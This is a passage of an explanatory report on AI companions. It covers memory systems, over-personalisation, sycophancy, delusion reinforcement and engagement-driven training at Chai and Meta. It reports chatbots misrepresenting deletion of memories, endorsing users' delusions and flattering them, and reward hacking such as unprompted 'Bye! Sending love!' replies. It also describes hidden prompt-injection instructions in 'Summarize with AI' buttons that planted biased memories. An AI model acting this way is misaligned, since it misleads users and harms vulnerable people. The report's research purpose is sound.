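Accuracy also varied by type of question. When every method could supply at most 1,000 tokens, the best search answered 98.4% of questions about something the user had said in one conversation, but only 74.4% of those that drew on several conversations and 69.3% of those about time. The memory systems scored higher on questions with no answer, by 76.7% to 70.0%, but there were only 30 of these, so the difference is two questions.

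The poor result for the full history is a reason not to rely on a huge context window. But the model in this experiment was small by 2026 standards, and the strongest models would probably make better use of the same text.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. In *CueMem* (2026), simple search answered 74% of the questions in LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory, but in *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) it answered only 49%. LoCoMo is also fairly easy, because its conversations run to only about 9,000 tokens (*UTILMEM*, 2026), which a talkative user could exceed in a few evenings.

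Most of these benchmarks resemble a quiz, but companion users rarely ask factual questions about their own past. They expect the companion to bring up relevant memories unprompted and to notice when circumstances change. Newer tests come closer to measuring these abilities. *MemOps* (2026), for example, checks whether a system recognises that a memory needs changing, changes it and then uses the new version.

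### When remembered facts do not fit

Better recall can make a companion worse if the companion brings up stored details at the wrong moment. Ruth might ask for a soup recipe and get a reply that mentions her interview, her sister and her views on coffee. Hu and colleagues call this over-personalisation and built OP-Bench to measure it.

They built profiles of 20 people from LoCoMo's conversations and had language models write questions for each one. Human reviewers checked the results, leaving 1,700 questions that test for three faults:

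- **Irrelevance (418 questions).** The reply includes personal details that the question doesn't call for. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. A hundred of these questions are bait, which sounds related to the user's interests but isn't about them.
- **Repetition (882 questions).** The system gives similar replies to different questions. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the replies.
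- **Sycophancy (400 questions).** The system agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. Half of these questions refer to plausible events that never happened, to see whether the system claims to remember them.

Hu and colleagues tested six language models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score in every case, by 26.2% to 61.1%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, along with its accuracy on LoCoMo. Higher scores are better in every column.

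| Memory system | OP-Bench, unrelated questions | OP-Bench, overall | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 83.1 | not tested |
| Simple search | 77.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

MEMOS had by far the best recall but was among the worst at leaving out unwanted memories. Simple search retrieved fewer of the right memories than MEMOS, but also fewer unwanted ones. Mem0's recall score is so low that something may have gone wrong in the set-up, since the same system answered 57% of LongMemEval's questions in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

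The comparison with no memory exaggerates the problem somewhat. A model with no information about a user can't mention their hobbies, so it is bound to score almost perfectly on avoiding irrelevant details. The differences between memory systems are more informative, as are the low scores on unrelated questions, where a good system would retrieve nothing.

Hu and colleagues found two main causes. The memory systems almost always returned something, even when no stored memory was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after allowing for length. Telling a model to check whether a memory was relevant helped. But the methods that raised OP-Bench scores most (by up to 20%) often reduced recall (by up to 8.5%), and methods that preserved recall raised scores by no more than 6.7%.

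The benchmark tests single replies to invented questions, using models that are no longer the best available, so current products may do better. Companion users may also welcome some personal references that would annoy them in a work assistant. But a companion that mentions the same few facts in every conversation will soon seem mechanical.

The results bear on a wider disagreement about how much personal information an AI system should have. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, worries about assistants that mix information from different parts of life, such as using someone's blood test results in career advice. thezvi replies that a human adviser would consider such information, and that doing so would probably improve the advice, provided the system serves the user and not the company. OP-Bench suggests that even a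 system built with good intentions can't yet be relied on to judge which facts belong in a reply.

### Deleting a memory

Suppose Ruth no longer wants Sam to know about her father. By then the information could be in the original conversation, an extracted note, a summary and an inferred profile. If she deletes only the note, the app may write it again from the conversation.

A chatbot may also mislead users who ask it to forget something. Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* describes tests of several assistants' memory settings. Sometimes the assistant deleted a memory on request. At other times it indicated that the memory was gone, and revealed only under further questioning that it was suppressing the information. Columbia Journalism Review dates the finding to July 2025.

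Bogen doesn't say how often this happened, and a reader who tried it with ChatGPT couldn't reproduce it. A chatbot's description of its own memory is also weak evidence, because the model may make it up. It would be more convincing if the assistant repeated the deleted fact in a new conversation after the user had removed every other copy. Either way, users can't rely on what the chatbot tells them about its memory. Bogen also found that xAI had instructed Grok never to confirm that it had changed or forgotten a memory. This at least stops Grok from confirming a deletion that may not have happened, but users still have to check for themselves.

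OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now distinguishes between suppressing information and deleting it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place. To remove the information, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

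Users can't easily confirm that they have found everything ChatGPT remembers about them. The memory summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT may use, and the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT can learn from them again if the user turns it back on. The most dependable choice is to use a temporary chat with personalisation switched off, which avoids creating the memory in the first place.

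Replika lets users add and delete visible memories, but it advises them to delete only when necessary because the companion may then forget other details. Its help page doesn't explain how to inspect or erase the deeper layer, which draws on the user's overall conversation history. Replika also says that the system keeps no permanent record of conversations, which is hard to reconcile with the existence of that layer. Claude's users can view and edit its summary of them. Meta shares its assistant's memories across a user's linked accounts, so something said through one account can affect replies in another.

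People other than the user can also add to an assistant's memory. Microsoft researchers found 31 companies that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Someone who clicked such a button could get biased advice weeks later without knowing why.

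### Testing a system that differs for every user

Developers usually test a model before release by sending it a fixed set of prompts and grading the replies, normally without giving it any information about the person asking. Bogen argues that such tests can miss risks that arise only when a model has access to someone's personal history. In OP-Bench's tests, for example, GPT-4o-mini resisted 81% of attempts to make it accept a false statement without memory, but between 38% and 44% with it.

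A company cannot realistically test a companion with every combination of memories. If the app stores 30 facts about a user and retrieves five for each reply, there are 142,506 possible sets of five, and each could produce a different answer to the same question. The stored facts also change from week to week. Updating the memory software can change how every user's companion behaves, even if the language model stays the same.

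Developers can narrow the problem by testing with a few invented users who represent the situations that worry them most. For a companion, these users might include a lonely teenager with months of chat history and an adult who has repeatedly mentioned a delusion. Asking the same questions with memory on and off shows whether memory caused a bad reply. At least one trial has made a similar comparison with real users.

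Invented histories will probably miss some of what builds up over months of real conversation. Real ones would make better tests, but they contain things that people told a companion in confidence, and thezvi expects privacy law to make testing with them very difficult. Outside researchers also depend on companies for access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying its personalised advertising. It said their work violated users' privacy, but the researchers disputed this.

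## How a user's own words steer the companion

Everything a companion stores about its user starts with something the user did or wrote. These actions range from ones that take almost no effort and reveal little to ones that take effort and reveal a great deal.

### What each kind of input reveals

| Input | Cost to the user | What it reveals | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | Nothing beyond using the product | That something held their attention | Whether they liked it |
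| Thumbs up or down | One tap | Whether they approved of a reply | Why, and whether the reply did them any good |
| Regenerated reply | One tap and a short wait | That they may have wanted something different | What they wanted instead |
| Edited reply | Some typing | The words they would have preferred | Whether they want the same in other situations |
| Written message | Typing, and often giving up some privacy | Facts, feelings and reasons in their own terms | Whether the account is complete, accurate or serious |
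| Authored character | Minutes or hours of writing | The kind of company they want | Whether that company is good for them |

A written message can show why someone did something, which taps and viewing time don't. If a user writes "My sister hasn't called since I lost out on the job", that one sentence gives the companion the relationship, the event and the grievance.

Messages also reveal things that users never state. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 messages each, about topics such as coursework, cooking and travel. The researchers then used two models to infer each student's politics from the chats. Claude Sonnet 4's descriptions were somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%, and both models did better on personality.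 The students judged the accuracy themselves, and people tend to accept vague, pleasant descriptions of their own character, so the personality results may be inflated.

Ratings are more deliberate than viewing time, but they record how a reply felt at that moment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

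A character description written by the user has the most lasting effect, because the app puts it into the prompt for every reply. One user in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* did this by hand, asking a chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, then pasting the text into one conversation after another and revising it repeatedly. The chatbot eventually claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

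### How a complaint hardens

Suppose Ruth mildly complains to Sam, her AI companion, that her sister Nell hasn't called since Ruth failed to get the job, but adds that Nell is probably busy. Sam replies that it hurts when family don't show up, ignoring the possible excuse. Ruth then writes that Nell was just as absent when their father was ill. Sam says this sounds like a pattern, and that Ruth has been carrying the family alone. Ruth answers that Nell has never cared about anyone but herself, and Sam offers to help her write a message asking for some distance.

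Neither of them has learned anything new about Nell's silence. She may not even know how the interview went.

Ruth's messages and Sam's replies all enter the context window, and the model produces a reply that fits the text so far. That reply will usually match Ruth's tone and accept her view of events, since hers is the only account the model has. Once Sam has called Nell's behaviour a pattern, another reply that treats it as one fits better than a reply that questions it. Ruth also reads the word "pattern", and it gives her a stronger way to put her next complaint.

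Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, measured a loop of this kind in extreme cases. They collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and had software label each message that endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every such message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with each turn:

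log-odds that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion = baseline + (strength × what remains of the user's influence) + (strength × what remains of the chatbot's own influence)

A matching equation covers the user's messages. The half-life in the table is the number of turns for half the influence to fade. The last column gives the average effect over whole conversations, where the influence of several messages can build up.

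| Influence | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user influences the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's own earlier messages influence it for much longer, with an average effect of 1.09 that roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. A large part of the process is therefore the chatbot staying consistent with what it has already said, in addition to its eagerness to agree with the user.

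The model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. That supports a two-way loop but doesn't prove one, because something outside the chat, such as a worsening illness, could make both sides' messages more delusional. The labelling is also imperfect, as human raters agreed with only about two-thirds of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional.

### Sycophancy and what memory adds

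Sycophancy includes flattery and bad advice, as well as agreement with false statements, which OP-Bench tested for. Agreement alone is not sycophancy. For example, if Nell really had ignored a dozen calls, Sam could fairly say that she was being unkind.

To test whether knowing a user makes models more sycophantic, Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other readers. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without any history, then with a student's real chats, and then with a memory profile condensed from those chats.

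| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with real chats (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Llama's result with profiles is not very reassuring, because the model may have written poor profiles. GPT 5.1 is the more interesting exception, because it had the same kinds of information as the other models and did not become more agreeable. It still failed to suggest any fault in 41% of cases when it had no history.

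The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect had more effect than the facts about the user. Some of the rise in sycophancy also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated, machine-written chats raised it by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. But when two of the models explained policies, their answers moved closer to a student's political views only if the model had guessed those views correctly.

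*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) looks at how memory software produces this effect. Its benchmark, MIST, has 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones. For each question, language models wrote an earlier conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. The tested model then answered the question with either the full conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had taken from it. The score is the share of answers that were right without any history but changed to the user's misconception when the model had the conversation or notes.

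With the full conversation, GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 1.1% of the science questions and 5.7% of the moral ones. With notes from Mem0, one of the systems in the OP-Bench tests, it changed its answer on 3.5% and 41.2%. For two other systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates on the moral questions were 34.3% and 18.1%.

Extracting notes seems to be the main cause. Replacing the full conversation with notes raised the rate on moral questions by 10 to 15 points, while introducing the same text as "memories" added only 4 to 9. The notes tended to include the user's belief but omit the assistant's objection to it. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. In Ruth's case, an app like this might store "Ruth's sister is unsupportive" and leave out any doubts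 Sam had raised.

The science results are much smaller than the moral ones, but they are clearer evidence of error. In MIST, the right answer to a moral question is the one most people would give, so a model that instead applies a user's remembered principle may be treating it as a preference to respect.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates the effect of describing the user to a model from the effect of having personal material in the prompt. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They sent these to 14 models with different texts placed before them, and counted the replies that agreed with a message when they should have corrected or qualified it.

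| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Profile of the person, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |

The matching profile raised agreement the most, but personal conversation from a different person also raised it. Every model became more agreeable with the matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because each message was written for one invented person, the matching profile may also have made that person's claim more believable.

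The user's tone made a bigger difference than any profile did. Without any added text, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that welcomed it. On that evidence, Ruth would get a more balanced answer if she asked Sam whether she was being unfair.

### How three chatbots answer people in distress

These experiments use set questions, but *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu et al., 2026) studies about 47,000 turns of real conversation from 531 transcripts. Users of Character.AI and Replika donated 145 of the transcripts. The other 386 came from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks, with memory between sessions.

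Software sorted each user message into one of five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate which rewards would best explain a chatbot's replies, and used those rewards to calculate how likely each type of reply was in each state. The result describes the chatbot's behaviour and doesn't show what its maker trained it to do. In most states, counting each type of reply gives nearly the same answer.

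When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than Character.AI (by 25 points) or Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its transcripts covered 112 characters whose settings the researchers couldn't see. The comparison is rough because people chose which Character.AI and Replika chats to donate, while the GPT-4.1 chats came from a planned study.

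GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its chance of answering internal distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. Replies that set a boundary, pushed back or referred the person elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week, but only 8% of these challenged what the user had said. The software missed about two-thirds of the replies in this group, so the true share is probably higher. Users' messages showed no matching shift.

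The companion could have interrupted Ruth's complaint at almost any point with a follow-up question, such as whether Nell knew about the result. If a companion asks fewer such questions as a relationship goes on, it has fewer chances to learn that its user's account is incomplete.

### Delusions: case reports and measured rates

The most serious concern is that a chatbot will strengthen a user's delusions. Much of the evidence comes from individual cases. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 reports of psychotic symptoms that began or worsened around the time someone was using a chatbot. Such cases often have other possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for instance, attributes the patient's illness to a substance. According to *The Parallel Consultation*,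 a review of how patients use chatbots, such reports can suggest how harm might happen but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Chat logs show more of what happened, but the logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* can't show how common it is, because all 19 people studied said that a chatbot had harmed them. Software labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but that category includes restating what the user said, which a good listener also does. It is more worrying that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

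Measured rates are low, and each one measures something different:

- **Patients.** Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.
- **Users.** OpenAI estimates, in a figure that Bergson and colleagues quote, that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.
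- **Conversations.** Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's sense of reality in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude conversations.

The rate Bergson and colleagues report isn't comparable to OpenAI's, although they say the two converge. OpenAI counts people who seem unwell, whether or not its chatbot contributed. The hospital count is probably too low because it depends on clinicians having asked about chatbots and recorded the answer. At ChatGPT's scale, 0.07% is still about 560,000 people a week.

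In 18 of the 28 cases in the hospital records, the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms. It seemed to set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode. This may mean that people in the early stages of an illness are especially vulnerable, although clinicians may also ask more questions during a first episode.

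Newer models do better, but unevenly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had other models write the replies. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 86.2% of the replies scored, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 86.2% is a misleading baseline because the researchers had picked these conversations for their bad replies. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, answered the same messages again, it showed delusional behaviour in only 50.3% of replies. Measured against that figure, GPT-5.4's improvement is smaller but still large.

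Every 100 earlier messages added to GPT-5.4's prompt raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points, even after the researchers controlled for how much delusional behaviour the earlier replies contained. A model can also seem to agree with a user while correcting them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a rater observed that GPT-5 consistently challenged a test user's false claims but often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them.

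### Adapting without agreeing

A companion can adapt to someone without taking their side. Sam could use Ruth's history to see why Nell's silence hurts, choose a gentle tone and still ask whether Nell knows about the job. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that a model giving personal advice should take account of how people see themselves and still offer constructive guidance. This seems achievable, since personal information made little or no difference to how often GPT 5.1 agreed in their experiment or Claude 4.6 Opus agreed in Meta's.

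Changes to the memory software can also help. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes with Mem0 and used a separate test of long-term recall to check that the system still remembered what it should.

| Change to Mem0 | Switched to user's wrong answer, moral | Switched to user's wrong answer, science | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
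| Take notes on the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Replace the notes with a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't reduce recall. But the version tested can't revise an old summary when circumstances change, so it would probably get worse over months of use. When the software took notes on the assistant's messages, it often recorded both the misconception and the correction as things the user believed.

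Bensal and colleagues think a better design would store each speaker's position separately, but they haven't tested one. Ruth's note might then read: "Ruth was hurt that Nell hadn't called. Sam suggested that Nell might not know about the job." Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose withholding the user's profile when a question calls for factual correction. That is harder for a companion than for a work assistant, because someone who writes a message like Ruth's wants comfort and may also need correcting.

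## How chatbots are trained to keep people talking

Training changes the model itself, and so the replies that everyone gets, while memory and conversation shape the prompt for one user at a time. Training makes some kinds of reply more likely than others, which partly determines whether Sam answers Ruth's complaint with sympathy, a question or a joke.

Companies usually train a chatbot in stages. They pre-train the model on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate examples of good replies. Next, they train it to write replies that people prefer. No formula can measure charm or tact, so they build a reward model to predict which replies people will like. They train the chatbot on these predictions, which cost far less than asking people about every reply.

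### Learning from who kept chatting

Chai, a companion app, published an early account of training for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning GPT-J, a small model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because standard conversation data had made it bland.

They took 50 million partial conversations from the app and labelled each chatbot reply by what the user did next, rather than paying people to judge it. A reply counted as good if the user kept chatting, or if the user didn't press the button to regenerate it. A small reward model learned to predict these labels. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged.

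Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Both figures are relative. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the reward model raised that to about 13. One thirty-day test compared different labels:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
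| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The training label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Someone may keep typing because a reply was irritating or left something unfinished, whereas pressing the regenerate button is a fairly clear sign of disappointment. In a separate test, reward models trained on star ratings lengthened conversations by at most about 10%. One trained to predict the top rating, which made up 84% of all ratings, had no clear effect. The paper is rough in places, with an "X%" where a result should be, but its retention tests used groups of about 10,000 new users.

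Training a chatbot to get another reply from the user can also make it unpleasant. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that users had sent to BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. They had it draft 20 replies at a time and picked one by predicting how the user would respond.

| What the selection aimed for | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Preference over the original, in points |
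|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original chatbot) | 17.0% | 9.0% | n/a |
| Any further message from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| A joyful message of at least five words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

The last column is the share of comparisons in which paid raters preferred the new reply, minus the share in which they preferred the original. Pang and colleagues suspect that the second version provoked people into replying once more. BlenderBot was a weak model by today's standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. However, a stronger model could presumably provoke people more skilfully.

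### Meta's training cycle

Meta has described its own process in much more detail in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta opened the product to the public in July 2024 and deployed eight of the versions after that. The stated goal was to increase engagement, and each version after the launch went through roughly the same cycle.

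**Collecting conversations.** Meta samples users' chats, filters the sample for privacy and safety, and removes near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, so that one popular character doesn't dominate. At least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions affect whether people stay.

Paid annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In some sessions they chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it comes.

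**Training the reward model.** The reward model gives each reply a score, and a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, a two-point gap 88% and a three-point gap 95%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose one reply asks Ruth what happened at the interview, another says job hunting is hard, and the annotator prefers the question. If the reward model scored the question one point lower, it gave that choice a 27% chance, and the penalty is 1.31. Once it scores the question one point higher, the penalty drops to 0.31.

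Scores are only meaningful for comparing replies to the same message. Meta learned this when it looked for difficult conversations by picking those with low average scores. Long conversations tended to score lower whatever their quality, so the selection contained four times too much role-play and romance. Meta now picks conversations where the scores of different replies vary widely.

In **rejection sampling**, a model drafts several replies for each sampled conversation, and the reward model scores them. If the highest-scoring reply passes a threshold, it becomes a training example. Chai had selected replies in a similar way during live chats, but Meta uses the selected replies to train the chatbot to write such replies itself. Some drafts come from models with 405 billion parameters, while the deployed chatbot has 70 billion and is cheaper to run.

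In the reinforcement learning stage, the chatbot writes several new replies to each message, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from a reference version. In one A/B test, training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on conversations with older versions.

This step improves one reply at a time, so it doesn't directly reward the chatbot for strategies that take several days to work. Longer-term engagement matters mainly in the last step, when Meta decides which version to deploy.

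Meta usually tests a new version of its chatbot on 10% of user traffic and compares it for seven days with the current version, which gets another 10%. Conversations with the version it deploys provide data for the next training cycle.

### Breadth and depth

Meta judges these tests by two measures:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who were active at all

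Nie and colleagues don't define the unit of engagement in the second formula, though their appendix mentions total messages sent. Suppose four users are active on 7, 3, 1 and 0 days of a seven-day test and send 70, 20, 3 and 0 messages. Breadth is (7/7 + 3/7 + 1/7 + 0/7) ÷ 4, or 0.39. Depth is 93 messages divided by three active users, or 31. The table shows how a single change affects each measure.

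| Change | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 31 |
| The heaviest user sends 140 messages instead of 70 | 0.39 | 54.3 (+75%) |
| The inactive user visits once and sends one message | 0.43 | 23.5 (−24%) |
| The user who sent three messages never opens the app | 0.36 | 45 (+45%) |

One person's heavier use can raise depth by three-quarters without changing breadth. Depth can also rise when nobody sends more messages, because the average goes up when a light user leaves. A company therefore needs both measures to tell growing use from a shrinking group of enthusiasts, though neither measure distinguishes good use from compulsive use.

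### Seven gains and a failure

The results for the eight versions released after the launch are below. The win rate is the share of test messages where the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
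| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improvements in both measures. That count is slightly generous, because V8's breadth fell, though by less than the margin of error. V14 had the largest gain in breadth and V13 the largest in depth, while V11 did well on both. If every change had lasted and built on the one before, depth would have risen by about 74% in total and breadth by about 21%, but the tests can't confirm that the changes lasted. Some of the gain came from new features. Letting characters generate pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in V9, and in V10 they began sending pictures unasked.

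V12 is the exception, because its users sent less even though the reward model scored it as the biggest advance of all. Meta attributes this to overfitting, meaning that V12 had learned to write replies that suited the reward model's errors. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving at what the score is supposed to measure.

Meta responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65% and ideally near 60%. The evidence for that limit is weak, since V14 (68.1%) and V11 (66.5%) both exceeded it and were among the most successful versions. The gap between a version's win rates on users' chats and on internal ones looks like a better warning sign. V12 scored 27 points higher on users' chats, and no other version had a gap of more than 11 points. Any threshold is still partly a guess, because there is only one failure to learn from.

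### How well a reward model knows what people like

The last reward model that Nie and colleagues evaluated agreed with annotators on 74.6% of pairs taken from existing conversations and 65.0% of pairs from chats that the annotators held themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Reward models also lose accuracy quickly. On pairs collected three months later, one trained on data up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on only 57.5% of those from existing conversations and 51.3% of those from the annotators' own chats.

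Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what is engaging. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs. Training raised one reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but accuracy barely changed from 59% when measured against one randomly chosen annotator per pair. The reward model therefore learns preferences that people share and misses individual ones, such as one user's dislike of being cheered up.

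Meta found several biases in users' reactions to chatbot replies. People often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs-ups scores long answers above questions. They also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies between uses such as romance and image generation, so a reward model can end up scoring the topic instead of the reply. Meta decided not to use these signals directly in reinforcement learning, but it used two of them, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, to help rank drafts in rejection sampling.

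In an earlier experiment, Meta trained its AI assistant directly on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicted when users would tap a heart on a reply. Meta combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested two weights for the heart prediction on live users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
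|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts raised them only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the chatbot learned to say "Bye! Sending love!" to people who weren't leaving, which is a form of reward hacking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

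Han and colleagues chose hearts because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But a reaction can correlate with retention without causing it, so a chatbot that keeps ending conversations could receive more hearts and still lose users.

Changing the reward model doesn't always correct a chatbot's behaviour. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The reward model may also have favoured cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis. Meta now cleans up its training conversations as well as the scoring.

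### The case for training on engagement

Meta's process made its chatbots less likely to lecture people or forget their character, faults that leave a companion of little use. Steerability is how well a chatbot keeps to the character its user has chosen. In deliberately awkward test chats, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

Needless refusals on users' chats also fell, from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15 according to the appendix, or from over 20% to under 5% according to the main text. The level is therefore uncertain, but both sets of figures show a drop of more than half. Meta also used failures from real traffic to correct a tendency to answer Hindi speakers in English, which the original training had not fixed.

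Han and colleagues argue more generally for learning from users, because annotators follow a company's guidelines and their judgements may not match what users want. For example, someone who enjoys a chatbot that plays a sarcastic pirate may not share an annotator's idea of good conversation.

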